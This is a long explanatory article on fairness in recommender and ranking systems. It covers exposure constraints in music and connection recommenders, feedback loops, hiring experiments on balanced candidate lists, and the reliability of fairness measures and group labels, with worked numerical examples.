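| 3 | 4 | 31 → 40 | 50 → 50 |

The 40 percent guarantee stops the decline only as long as it stays in place. The 50 percent guarantee changes the data enough for the next model to divide exposure evenly without it. But if women's share of plays then slips to 49 percent, their exposure falls to 48 percent and then 46. Real systems usually keep older data too, which slows both the decline and the recovery.

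The outcome also depends on how listeners respond. Suppose they play 12 percent of the men's songs they see and 8 percent of the women's. Equal exposure then produces 60 plays for men for every 40 for women, so without the rule the model would go back to 31 percent. If each group appears 1,000 times per round, men lead by 40 plays after one round and by 120 after three.

### Moving women up music lists

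For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) first interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that platforms should promote music by women. One wanted the change to be gradual, because otherwise users might "perceive it as something bad and leave the platform".

The researchers then tested a common recommender on data from about 112,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Women made up 25.4 percent of the recommended artists, almost the same as their share of past listening. But the first woman on a list appeared at rank 7.8 on average, and the first man at rank 1.6. In random lists, with slightly fewer women overall, the first woman appeared at rank 4.3. (Part of the difference could arise if women appeared mostly in certain listeners' lists.)

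The remedy moves every male artist down a fixed number of places, λ. With λ = 7, a man in first place competes as if he were eighth, so a woman in seventh place goes to the top. In the simulation, each user played all ten recommended artists, the model retrained on the added plays, and the cycle ran 20 times.

With λ = 7, women's share of recommendations rose almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening, and with λ = 20 it rose more than 6 points above it. Ranking quality, measured by NDCG, fell by an average of 4.9 and 15.0 percent, respectively. The rule had to move fewer artists over the rounds because the model had started to recommend more women by itself. The gains compounded, as they do under the 50 percent guarantee in the example above, but women still received less than a third of the recommendations, short of the half that some of the musicians had wanted.

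The gains compounded largely because the simulated users played everything they were recommended, so each woman who entered a top ten was certain to gain a play.

A follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024), relaxed that assumption by comparing four kinds of listener over five rounds. The first played all ten artists, the second played each with a probability of one half, and the third worked down the list and might stop at any point. The fourth behaved like the third but was 10 percent more likely to play men. The choice of re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the kind of listener did. The gains held but changed little from round to round, which is better evidence that a constraint keeps working than that its effects grow. The 10 percent preference for men was also a mild bias to test.

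The quota method FA\*IR, with a target of 50 percent, helped women less than moving the first woman on each list to the top. This is consistent with how lenient FA\*IR's minimums are.

There is also some evidence from real listeners. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a 2020 field study at Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues found that recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing rise in women's share of the music that users chose for themselves.

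### Equal exposure, unequal networks

In a simulation of "people you may know" suggestions, the majority group's lead in connections grew even with equal exposure. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) modelled a network of 1,000 members, 65 percent of them in the majority group. Majority members began with about 30 percent more connections on average. Without a constraint, their lead grew to 60 percent after 2,500 steps.

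The researchers then required equal average exposure for members of the two groups. The majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5 to 66.3 percent, close to its share of the population. The gap in connections still grew, though more slowly. Minority members ended with 2.1 more connections on average than they would have had without the rule.

The rule controls who appears in the suggestions but not who receives them. In the simulation, people with larger networks get suggestions more often and accept more of them, and majority members start with larger networks.

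A second rule equalised expected connections instead of exposure. Every new connection has two ends, the person who received the suggestion and the person it showed. Under this rule, majority members held 65.4 percent of the ends on the shown side, almost exactly their population share. But they held 68.7 percent of all new ends, which implies about 72 percent on the receiving side. The gap therefore kept growing, although more slowly than under equal exposure.

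Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler model of where such a network ends up. People join one at a time, and each connects to one existing member. The system tends to suggest members who already have many connections, and newcomers prefer their own group. Suppose the minority is 35 percent of members, and newcomers accept 70 percent of suggestions from their own group and 30 percent from the other. In the long run, the minority holds 32.2 percent of connections without a constraint and 33.3 percent with equal exposure. Equal exposure therefore closes about two-fifths of the gap between the minority's share of connections and its share of members.

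In this model everyone asks for a connection once, so the rest of the gap comes from people's preference for their own group. Closing the gap requires a rule that adjusts to the network's current state and makes 35 percent of newcomers connect to a minority member. In the larger simulation, a designer would also have to address how often each group receives suggestions.

The results of the music and network simulations are compatible. In both, the constraint kept exposure more even for as long as it ran. In the 2021 music simulation, every appearance led to a play, whereas in the network simulation, equal exposure led to different numbers of connections. The majority in the network also had a second source of growth that the rule didn't affect. Akpinar and colleagues say designers should check the assumptions behind this second source. For example, someone with a very large network might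 stop looking for suggestions and wait for invitations.

### The loop without a constraint

The loop doesn't always hurt the smaller group. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, retrained six recommenders 100 times on Last.fm data and tracked how much music came from each user's own country. None of the recommenders had a fairness constraint. Local music made up about 18 percent of listening at the start.

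| Recommender | Change in local share of recommendations | Initial ranking quality (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular songs | −47.5 percent | 0.03 |
| NeuMF | −39.7 percent | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2 percent | 0.12 |
| BPR | −6.6 percent | 0.13 |
| LightGCN | −3.5 percent (not significant) | 0.14 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4 percent (not significant) | 0.26 |

A 39.7 percent fall takes local music from about 18 percent of recommendations to about 11 percent. The models that kept the most local music were also the most accurate, so a company might avoid much of the loss by choosing a different model. But the researchers used default settings, and better tuning could change how the models rank.

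Most of the models increased American music's share, but that increase didn't account for all of the local losses. In many countries, music from elsewhere gradually replaced local songs. Averages also hid changes for individual users. ItemKNN preserved the overall local share but moved individual users' mix of local, American and other music further from its starting point than any other personalised model did.

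In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach added constraints to a similar loop and ran it for 50 rounds, with popular and less popular items as the groups. They tested two re-ranking methods, xQuAD and a calibration method that matches each user's usual mix of popular and niche items. On a large set of film ratings, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout, but only with a high weight on the fairness goal. On a dataset with far fewer ratings per item, the methods often had little effect, which is discouraging for small providers because they usually have little data.

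The re-ranking stayed on in every round, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company turned it off.

### Acting before the history builds up

If a recommender system learns from the results of early luck, it may be best to correct for that luck before much data exists. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, tested this in a model where all users agree on which creators are better. The system shows each user one creator at a time, and the user follows a creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

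The method shows each ordered pair of creators to the same number of users. With three creators, A the best and C the worst, there are six ordered pairs, and in the smallest case one user sees each. In the first step, everyone follows the creator they see, so each creator gets two followers. In the second step, A gains two followers, the users who saw A after B or C, and B gains one, the user who saw B after C. The totals are 4, 3 and 2, the same order as the creators' quality. Both orders of each pair are necessary because whoever appears first gains a follower regardless of quality.

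After those two steps, the system can go back to recommending popular creators. Jaoua and colleagues call a result fair to a creator whose rank by followers is at least as high as their rank by quality. In simulations with 100 creators, each creator got a fair result in at least 80 percent of runs. The lowest rate for any creator was 57 percent when the system recommended by popularity from the start and 58 percent when it recommended at random. Users found good creators about as quickly as before.

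The researchers then started the simulation from real ratings of 100 film noir titles. When it started with less than 5 percent of the rating history, the method still did best, and more than 70 percent of outcomes were fair. Its advantage had disappeared at 5.3 percent. With more history, fair outcomes fell to about 40 percent, and recommending by popularity did better.

One cause is that the groups of users are no longer comparable. If the second-best film happens to be shown to people who already follow the best one, it gains no followers, while a worse film shown to newcomers does. Some unfair results also become permanent. For example, once everyone follows the best and third-best films, nobody in this model will ever follow the second-best.

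This supports acting early, but the 5 percent threshold shouldn't guide a real service, because real people follow creators other than their favourite and disagree about quality. The method is also designed for fairness between individual creators, so it could reproduce a gap between groups if users' shared idea of quality is biased.

### After a boost ends

The best live evidence on whether a system learns from a temporary change comes from an experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared.

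In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 percent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the others. The campaign backfired, with late-night use 14.75 percent higher and total use 2.18 percent higher in the boosted group that week. Total use stayed about 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the boost ended.

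Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it rarely showed them any, and so lacked the data to correct its estimate. The campaign made it show them these videos, and it kept using what it learned. A system that seldom recommends a singer could underestimate the singer's appeal in the same way, and an exposure constraint could help correct that.

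But the lasting changes in the feed don't fit this explanation well. Users get about 400 videos a day, including about eight of celebrity entertainment. In the eight weeks after the campaign, that category's share of recommendations was 0.58 percent higher in the boosted group, or about one extra video every three weeks. The share for games was 3.9 percent higher, or about four extra videos a week. Luo and colleagues show that categories popular with fans of celebrity content tended to gain more, as they would if the system had revised its estimate of users' tastes. A late-night habit could also explain part of this, if people prefer games at that hour.

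The statistics also overstate the certainty of the results, because the tests for use during the campaign count each day of one person's activity as a separate observation. The effects in that week are large enough to remain after correcting for this. But if the tests for content categories also count days separately, the tiny lasting rise in celebrity content could be due to chance.

Even a clear shift between categories would be only indirect evidence about groups of providers. Extra recommendations for games could all go to a few famous gaming channels while small gaming creators lose exposure. The celebrities in this campaign each had at least 100,000 followers, so they were not overlooked either. The longest-lasting effect was on how much people used the app, which can rise without any change in who gets exposure.

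There is little evidence from live systems on whether the recommendation lists themselves stay changed. Pinterest's follow-up after nine months had no control group, and at Spotify the differences between users given personalized lists and users given bestseller lists faded soon after the experiment. A direct test would recommend more songs by women to a random group of listeners for a month, stop, and then compare women's share of recommendations in that group and a comparison group over the following months. If one model learns from both groups, some of the gain would spread to the comparison group, and the test would understate the gain.

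### What the simulated users do

All of these simulations need a rule for how people respond to recommendations, and the rules differ greatly.

| Simulation | Response to recommendations |
|---|---|
| Ferraro and colleagues, 2021 | Play all ten artists |
| Lesota and colleagues | Play one of ten songs, with the first about 2.5 times as likely as the tenth |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | Choose one of 30 items at random and usually rate it about 4 out of 5 |
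| Akpinar and colleagues | Connect more readily if they have large networks, shared contacts or similar traits |
| Jaoua and colleagues | Follow only creators better than all those they already follow |

In the two music simulations and the one with ratings, simulated users never reject a whole list or leave the service. If the system recommends an unsuitable song, a user may play it anyway, and the next model learns that the song was a good choice. Real listeners can skip songs, and if they often skip the ones that a constraint adds, the next model may rank those songs lower, and the constraint will have to change the rankings more each round. Akpinar and colleagues warn that more exposure could harm a group if users discriminate against it.

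Simulated users also tend to discover new items only through the recommender. Real people hear songs from friends, on the radio or through search, which could weaken the feedback loop, or strengthen it if those sources favour the same artists.

These simplifications are less of a problem when comparing two methods under the same rule than when predicting how large an effect will be or how long it will take. A "round" has no fixed length in real time, so 20 rounds could be 20 days on one service and several years on another.

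The simulations also keep the same providers throughout. Artists don't quit after being ignored or record more after finding an audience. No new artists join either, whereas on a real service, a gap that had closed among current artists could reopen as others join with no listening data.

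## Does fairer exposure lead to fairer outcomes?

Exposure matters to most providers because it may lead to benefits such as a sale, a job offer or a new fan. The live tests measured different steps in this process. LinkedIn counted messages to candidates, Kiva counted loans that visitors added to their baskets, and a video platform counted new followers. An exposure constraint controls only the first step, who is shown. If users treat two groups differently at a later step, equal exposure still produces unequal results.

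### Small differences at every step

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters look for candidates on behalf of employers. For the average vacancy, a recruiter viewed about 106 CVs, clicked on 24 and contacted 23 people. About 15 percent of those contacted, or three or four people per vacancy, replied positively. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

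Suppose a recruiting site gives men and women equal exposure, but women do slightly worse at each later step.

| Step | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recruiter notices the profile | 800 (80 percent) | 760 (76 percent) |
| Recruiter makes contact | 80 (10 percent) | 68.4 (9 percent) |
| Employer hires | 16 (20 percent) | 12.3 (18 percent) |

No single difference is larger than four percentage points, but women end up with 23 percent fewer hires. To reach 16 hires, they would need 1.3 times as much exposure as men. If k is the number of women hired for each man hired from the same exposure, then equal totals require

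women's share of exposure = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is 0.77, so women need 56.5 percent of the exposure. Out of a total of 2,000, that is 1,130 for women and 870 for men, which gives each group 13.9 hires.

Re-ranking can't fully offset a large gap in how often people choose each group. In the list of six job applicants, the top three places carry 64.5 percent of the exposure, so the three women can't get more than that. If employers chose women less than 55 percent as often as men for the same exposure, the women would still be chosen less often overall, even with all three at the top. The formula also assumes that extra exposure works as well as the exposure a group already had, which didn't seem to be true of saves on Pinterest.

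### Balanced lists of candidates

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, directly measured how people choose among the candidates they are shown. They wrote eight similar fictional profiles for each of 14 occupations and randomly gave each profile a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. They recruited more than 4,900 people in the United States online. Each person saw one list of eight profiles and ranked the four candidates they would recommend to a friend. The lists were 25, 50 or 75 percent women, and about 100 participants saw each version.

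With balanced lists, the choices in ten of the occupations did not differ significantly from chance. Women are about 5 percent of orthopaedic surgeons, but they got 47 percent of the recommendations when they made up half of the list. In the other four occupations, the choices were unbalanced even though the lists were balanced.

| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Women among the four chosen from a balanced list |
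|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| Nanny | 94 percent | 58 percent |
| Urologist | 9 percent | 47 percent |
| Dermatologist | 49 percent | 45 percent |

Participants clearly preferred female gynaecologists and nannies, mostly because of the women taking part. By the formula above, male gynaecologists would need roughly 60 percent of the places to get half of the recommendations. The results for the other two occupations are much weaker. Neither would be significant after a strict correction for testing 14 occupations, and the result for urologists comes almost entirely from six participants who chose no women, when one or two would be expected by chance.

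Peng and colleagues describe balanced lists as a way to correct bias, but they define bias as a departure from the mix of people on the list. In seven occupations, including plumbers and software engineers, participants chose women roughly in proportion to their share of the list, whether that share was a quarter, half or three-quarters. Balancing the list gave these participants more women to choose from without changing their preferences, and they chose more women because they had no strong preference to begin with.

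When an employer has one vacancy, the first choice matters most. Participants' first choices showed no statistically significant gender preference in any occupation. But with only 100 participants per list, the test would miss a true 60–40 preference about half the time.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real labour markets often have too few women to balance every list. Women are 3.5 percent of plumbers, so each would have to appear about 28 times as often as each man. Unlike a song, which any number of people can play, a plumber can take only one job at a time, so extra exposure doesn't help her once she has been hired.

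### From fixed lists to rankings

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested fair rankings in a large online study that simulated hiring with data from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. The rankings could increase the number of people chosen from under-represented groups, but the benefit depended on the job and the employers' preferences. This agrees with the results for balanced lists.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, studied national origin rather than gender. In a crowdsourced experiment, participants saw 10 or 20 candidates for one of ten jobs in Western Europe and shortlisted one or three. The candidates' names, past employers and schools suggested either a European or a non-European background, and the two groups were the same size.

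The researchers measured exposure and shortlisting separately. If participants shortlist 20 percent of the European candidates and 15 percent of the others, the relative disparity is

(0.20 − 0.15) ÷ 0.20 = 0.25

even if both groups had exactly the same exposure. Fabris and colleagues found that balanced visibility did not necessarily lead to balanced shortlists. From the experiment and interviews with 12 professional recruiters, they conclude that the result also depends on the shortlisting task, the page design and the recruiters' own strategies and assumptions. They point out, too, that recruiters read further down a list than ordinary web users do. The usual exposure formula comes from web search, so it may overstate how much a recruiter's attention falls with rank.

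### When the algorithm and the manager agree

Balanced shortlists can fail to make hiring more diverse even if nobody is prejudiced. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed nearly 800,000 applications to technology firms and found that gender-balanced shortlists did little to diversify hires when the screening algorithm used much the same criteria as the hiring manager.

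Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply for one job, and ability is distributed the same way in both groups. The algorithm shortlists the five best men and the five best women, and the manager hires the best person on the shortlist.

If the algorithm and the manager judge ability identically, the best of all 100 applicants is always on the shortlist and always gets the job. That person is a woman 10 percent of the time, the same as without the rule. If their criteria are unrelated, the shortlist is effectively a random draw from each group by the manager's criteria. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the manager's top choice, so the chance of hiring a woman rises to 50 percent. But the manager is choosing the best of ten random applicants instead of the best of 100, so the new employee ranks on average at about the 91st percentile by the manager's criteria instead of the 99th.

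Measured against women's share of the applicants, the first case is fair, but it falls short if the firm wants equal numbers.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a compromise in which the algorithm shortlists people the manager would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the manager's criteria. In simulations based on the applications, this significantly increased the number of women hired, with little loss of quality. Their study did not test the approach on live vacancies.

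### Evidence from working recruiters

At Jobindex, recruiters can start with a list of recommended candidates or skip it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared how evenly each approach treated men and women with similar qualifications. Recruiters' own searches produced more balanced results than the recommender did. The most balanced results came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people.

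This evidence comes from real vacancies over more than two years. However, recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed, so some of the difference may come from the jobs themselves. The site also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so its recruiters had less opportunity to favour one gender than the people in the other experiments.

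Employers can also try to influence hiring decisions directly, without a ranking rule. *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which training for managers made hiring more diverse. The training was a voluntary video, and the analysis covered 10,433 openings, whether or not the manager had watched it.

More exposure might eventually change employers' minds too, if they hire people they would otherwise have passed over and those hires go well. Baumann and Kübler (2025), in *Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?*, registered an experiment, scheduled to run until August 2026, on algorithms that try out candidates they are less certain about. It measures hires, managers' beliefs about men's and women's ability, and how much weight managers give to early good or bad experiences.

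### Constraining income instead

If exposure is an unreliable route to a fair outcome, a designer could try to constrain the outcome itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, do this for income, which they define broadly enough to include orders and other benefits. They calculate it as

income = exposure × income per unit of exposure

where the second factor can change with time or place.

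Suppose two equally relevant restaurants, A and B, compete in 100 searches at lunchtime and 100 in the afternoon. A ranks first at lunchtime and B ranks first in the afternoon, so each gets an exposure of 163. If a unit of exposure brings in 0.10 meals at lunchtime and 0.02 in the afternoon, A sells 11.3 meals and B sells 8.3, so A sells 36 percent more with the same exposure.

The method tries to make each item's total income proportional to its relevance. It chooses rankings to maximise

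ranking quality − γ × average of (A's income × B's relevance − B's income × A's relevance)²

over all pairs of items, where γ sets the weight on fairness. At each rank, it gives a bonus to items whose income has fallen behind.

In the four simulated settings that Li and colleagues report in detail, unfairness in income fell by 53 to 95 percent compared with ranking by relevance, and ranking quality fell by 10 to 12 percent. Unfairness was 6 to 11 percent lower than with the best existing fairness method. But the researchers adapted all the existing methods to target income too, so this comparison doesn't show how much inequality an ordinary exposure constraint would leave.

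The income data were partly artificial. The researchers took sales patterns from real advertising campaigns and an online shop and assigned them to unrelated search results, which removes any link between an item and its income. On a real site, a restaurant may sell little because its prices are high or its photos are bad. A rule that equalises income would then send it more customers and take them from a competitor that had done better with the same exposure. The method also can only be used if the income per unit of exposure is known in advance.

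### Different providers, different needs

Some providers want sales now, while others mainly want people to know they exist. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, let each provider put its own value on being seen and on making a sale:

gain per unit of exposure = value of being seen + relevance × value of a sale

A ranking is fair if every provider gets the same fraction of its expected gain, a target that the platform and the provider would ideally negotiate. The EquityRank algorithm maximises ranking quality minus a penalty for unequal fractions.

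If two otherwise similar sellers have the same target for expected gain, the rule gives less exposure to the one that values exposure more. Suppose two brands have a relevance of 0.5 and value a sale at 100. An established brand values being seen at 10, so it gains 60 per unit of exposure. A new brand values being seen at 100, so it gains 150. The new brand then reaches the same target with only 40 percent as much exposure. A seller could therefore get more exposure by claiming to value it less. The platform could correct this by setting a higher target for the new brand, but then the result depends mostly on how the targets are negotiated. Tu and colleagues suggest that targets could protect disadvantaged providers, or could give better returns to merchants who pay higher promotional fees, which is close to ordinary advertising.

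Tests of EquityRank used past data about musical instruments, video games, local businesses in Alaska and beer, and they included the comparison missing from *Beyond Exposure*. FairCo, an existing method aimed at fair exposure, reduced the typical gap between providers to between 7 and 36 percent of its size under ranking by relevance. The best version of EquityRank reduced it to less than 0.4 percent. (These figures are square roots of the published scores, which square the gaps.) A constraint on exposure removed most of the inequality in gains, though users in these tests bought purely according to relevance, without prejudice against any provider.

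A much simpler rule, which picks the provider furthest behind its target and shows that provider's most relevant item, came close to EquityRank on three datasets and beat it on the beer data. EquityRank kept recommendations more relevant to users and better matched each provider's preferred mix of views and sales. But the researchers drew all the preferences and targets at random, so the tests don't show whether real sellers would be more satisfied.

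Another possible target is user retention. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies sites that match people with one another, argues that fair exposure doesn't necessarily keep users active, and optimises retention instead. This directly serves the platform's interest, but it could give the least exposure to people who would stay however badly the site treated them.

### Is a platform responsible for what users choose?

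Some argue that a platform should be responsible only for how it divides exposure. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents this view and attributes it to Singh and Joachims. In its account, exposure is the right thing to measure because recruiters give most of their attention to the top of the list, whoever they end up hiring. The platform controls the ranking, but employers and buyers make their own decisions, sometimes for good reasons that a website shouldn't try to correct, such as a patient's preference for a female gynaecologist.

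Compensating for unequal choices can also disadvantage the wrong people. Suppose half of the employers on a site treat men and women equally and the other half never hire women. With equal exposure, women get half as many jobs as men. The site can equalise the totals by giving women two-thirds of the exposure everywhere. Women then get twice as many jobs as men at the fair employers, but still get none at the prejudiced ones. The discrimination continues, and men who apply to fair employers are less likely to be hired.

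The opposing view is that a fair-ranking method misses its own aim if fair visibility doesn't lead to fair selection, since Fabris and colleagues note that such methods assume it will. The interview study *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) defines fairness to cover both recruiters and the platforms they use.

The platform also influences users' choices. It decides whether a recruiter sees a name and a photo, how much of a profile is visible before a click, and often how many people appear on a page. If it trains its model on recruiters' choices, it also bears some responsibility for them.

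The case for holding a platform responsible is strongest for the steps it designs and can observe. Jobindex can't aim for equal hiring because it never learns who got the job, but it can compare how often recruiters click on and contact similarly qualified men and women. If there is a gap at either step, hiding names or changing the page may address the cause more directly than ranking one group higher.

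## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Comparing how a site treats different groups requires a measure of disparity and a label for each person's group. Two measures can give opposite results on the same lists, and wrong labels can make a site appear to meet a quota it missed. Researchers have tested most of the methods on old data, often from settings where nobody has an obvious claim to exposure.

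### Two sets of recommendations, three measures

Suppose a service recommends two songs to each of six listeners from a catalogue of three songs by men and three by women. In set A, every listener gets the same hit and one other song. In set B, four songs appear three times each and two never appear.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances of the men's songs | 6, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Appearances of the women's songs | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
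| Catalogue coverage | 100 percent | 67 percent |
| Gini coefficient | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Women's share of places | 33 percent | 25 percent |

Coverage is the share of songs that appear at least once. Set A is fairer by coverage and by women's share, but set B is fairer by the Gini coefficient. If the third man's places in set B went to the second woman, women would have half of all places, and set B would become the fairer set by women's share. Coverage and the Gini coefficient would stay the same, because neither depends on who made the songs.

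Conflicts like this also occur with real data. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, compared seven recommenders on six public datasets. On Last.fm music data, a nearest-neighbour method covered more of the catalogue than a neural network (43 percent against 40 percent), but the neural network had the lower Gini coefficient (0.89 against 0.91).

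Most of the measures ranked the seven recommenders in a similar order, so a large difference in evenness usually shows up whichever measure a researcher uses. The choice of measure matters more when two systems are close in evenness, or when a researcher wants to know how fair a single system is.

### Scores that failed or never changed

Rampisela and colleagues examined eight measures of how evenly a system exposes individual items, regardless of relevance. As originally written, the entropy measure could not be computed for any recommender on any dataset. It takes the logarithm of each item's share of places, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single item that nobody sees breaks the calculation. The correction is to leave such items out of the sum. (Information theory normally counts them as zero, which has the same effect.)

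Another measure compares each item's exposure to each user with what a random list would give. On each dataset, it had exactly the same value for all seven recommenders. When each user gets one list, the measure adds up the same position weights whichever items are in the list, so it can't distinguish a system that shows everyone the same ten songs from one that shows each person different songs.

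A third measure counts the items that receive at least an even share of the recommendations, rounded down. If 100 users are each shown ten items from a catalogue of 5,000, an even share is 0.2 recommendations per item, which rounds down to zero. Every item meets that threshold, so the system gets a perfect score whatever it recommends.

The same example shows why other scores are hard to interpret. With 1,000 places, coverage can't exceed 20 percent, so a score of 18 percent is close to the best possible. The Gini coefficient can't fall below 0.80, a value that would normally suggest extreme concentration. Comparing coefficients from services with different numbers of users and items is therefore risky.

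The proposed correction rescales each score between the worst and best results that the number of places allows. The worst case is that everyone gets the same ten items, which covers 0.2 percent of the catalogue. A coverage of 18 percent then becomes

(0.18 − 0.002) ÷ (0.20 − 0.002) = 0.90

Rescaling doesn't change which system ranks first on a measure. It barely changed the scores on the Last.fm data, because there were several places for every item.

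Correcting the measures doesn't make their scores comparable with one another. The recommender with the most even exposure on Last.fm scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on entropy, even though all three corrected measures run from 0 (least fair) to 1 (fairest).

Jain's index is the square of the total number of places, divided by the number of items times the sum of their squared appearances. Squaring makes it very sensitive to a single very popular item. In one artificial test, 1,000 users got ten places each from a catalogue of 10,000 items. At one stage, one item was on every user's list and almost every other place went to a different item. Coverage was 0.90, but by the formula Jain's index was only 0.01. The Gini coefficient for the same lists works out at 0.19, which looks fairly even. Choosing between these measures therefore partly involves a value judgement about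 whether it is a serious disparity for one item to reach everyone while thousands of others get equal exposure.

Rampisela and colleagues recommend using the original measures only to compare systems. To judge how close a system is to the fairest possible result, they recommend the corrected versions of Jain's index, coverage, entropy and the Gini coefficient. They also recommend the corrected version of the third measure above, but only when there are at least as many places as items. They advise against using the measure that never changed and two others.

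All of these measures treat equal exposure for every item as the ideal, so they can't replace a target for providers or groups.

### Fairness and relevance in one score

A fairness score also has to be weighed against relevance. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of re-ranking the same Last.fm recommendations. Borda count combines rankings by points, and CombMNZ combines normalised scores.

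| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's index (higher is fairer) | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Coverage (higher is fairer) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Gini coefficient (lower is fairer) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| NDCG (higher is more relevant) | 0.181 | 0.119 |

The methods differ only slightly on the fairness measures, but the relevance of their recommendations differs by a third. A reader who compared only coverage would choose the method that gives users much less relevant recommendations.

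The study combines relevance and fairness with a Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither can be improved without worsening the other. To find it, an algorithm first gives users items they chose in held-back data. It then replaces the most-shown items with the least-shown ones, step by step, and records the best combinations of relevance and fairness. The designer picks a reference point on the frontier, by default halfway along it. The best system is the one whose two scores are closest to that point.

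Suppose the reference point is 0.8 for both relevance and fairness. System A scores 0.2 for relevance and 0.8 for fairness, and system B scores 0.45 for both. A has the higher average (0.50 against 0.45), but B is closer to the reference point (0.49 away against 0.60). This is because straight-line distance squares each shortfall, which penalises one large shortfall more than two moderate ones.

Across six datasets and 12 pairs of measures, averaging and distance ranked different systems first in 29 percent of cases. In tests with artificial recommendations, they did so in 74 percent. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that averaging is unreliable, but this assumes that their own method is correct. They also show that adding the two shortfalls without squaring them first ranks systems exactly as averaging does. The two methods therefore disagree because they penalise unbalanced results differently,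 and people can reasonably differ on how large that penalty should be.

The algorithm seems to find the frontier accurately. Most datasets are too large to search completely, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of 100 items for a single user. On samples of two to five users, which are small enough to search completely, at least 93 percent of the frontiers it found were exactly right.

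A bigger problem is that real recommenders fall far short of the frontier, which depends on knowing what users will choose. On a dataset of shared videos, the most relevant system had an NDCG of 0.038 and a Jain's index of 0.02, while a nearest-neighbour method had 0.009 and 0.48. The frontier there is nearly perfect on both scales, so the nearest-neighbour method is clearly closer to it, even though its recommendations are about a quarter as relevant. Systems closer to the frontier tended to be less relevant on this dataset. A company that used only the joint score could pick a system that few users would want, so it should also report the two scores separately.

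### A quota with wrong labels

Most methods that set a target share for a group need to know who belongs to that group. Websites often have to guess this from names or photos, and some laws forbid them from collecting data on certain characteristics.

Suppose software mislabels the gender of 10 percent of women and 10 percent of men, and a site fills 40 percent of each list with people labelled as women. The true share of women in each list depends on the proportion of women in the pool.

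| Women in the pool | Women among those labelled as women | Women in a list that "meets" the 40 percent quota |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 42 percent |
| 20 percent | 69 percent | 29 percent |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 13 percent |

In the second row, 100 candidates include 20 women and 80 men. The software labels 18 of the women correctly but also labels eight men as women, so 18 of the 26 people labelled as women are women. With the same error rates, that share would be lower if women made up less of the pool. In a list of 100 places with 40 people labelled as women, about 28 of those 40 are women, as are one or two of the 60 people labelled as men.

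These figures assume that mislabelled people are as likely to be picked as anyone else with the same label. If the relevance scores favour men, men mislabelled as women will often rank above actual women, and the true share of women will be even lower. As at Pinterest, a check that uses the same labels would miss the error, so the company would have to verify a sample of labels by hand.

When some people have no gender label, women's share of a list can only be given as a range. If a list has 40 known women, 40 known men and 20 people without a label, women hold between 40 and 60 percent of the places.

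### Ranking with probabilities

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, replace labels with probabilities. A system might estimate from a person's name, for example, that she is 60 percent likely to be a woman. Four such people would count as four women if the system used the most likely label, but as 2.4 women under this method. The algorithm looks for the most useful ranking in which, for every group and every position k,

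sum of the group's probabilities in the first k places ≤ the group's limit × (1 + slack)

The slack allows for chance and shrinks further down the list. Some slack is unavoidable. If each of 25 people is equally likely to be a man or a woman, one gender will fill at least 16 of the 25 places 23 percent of the time, regardless of their order.

The method guarantees that, with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95 percent, no group's true number exceeds its limit by more than a stated percentage at any position. It also guarantees that the ranking is at least as useful as any that meets a slightly stricter version of that requirement. These guarantees hold for the exact solution, which can take too long to find, so the practical algorithm gives somewhat weaker ones. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller excess in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

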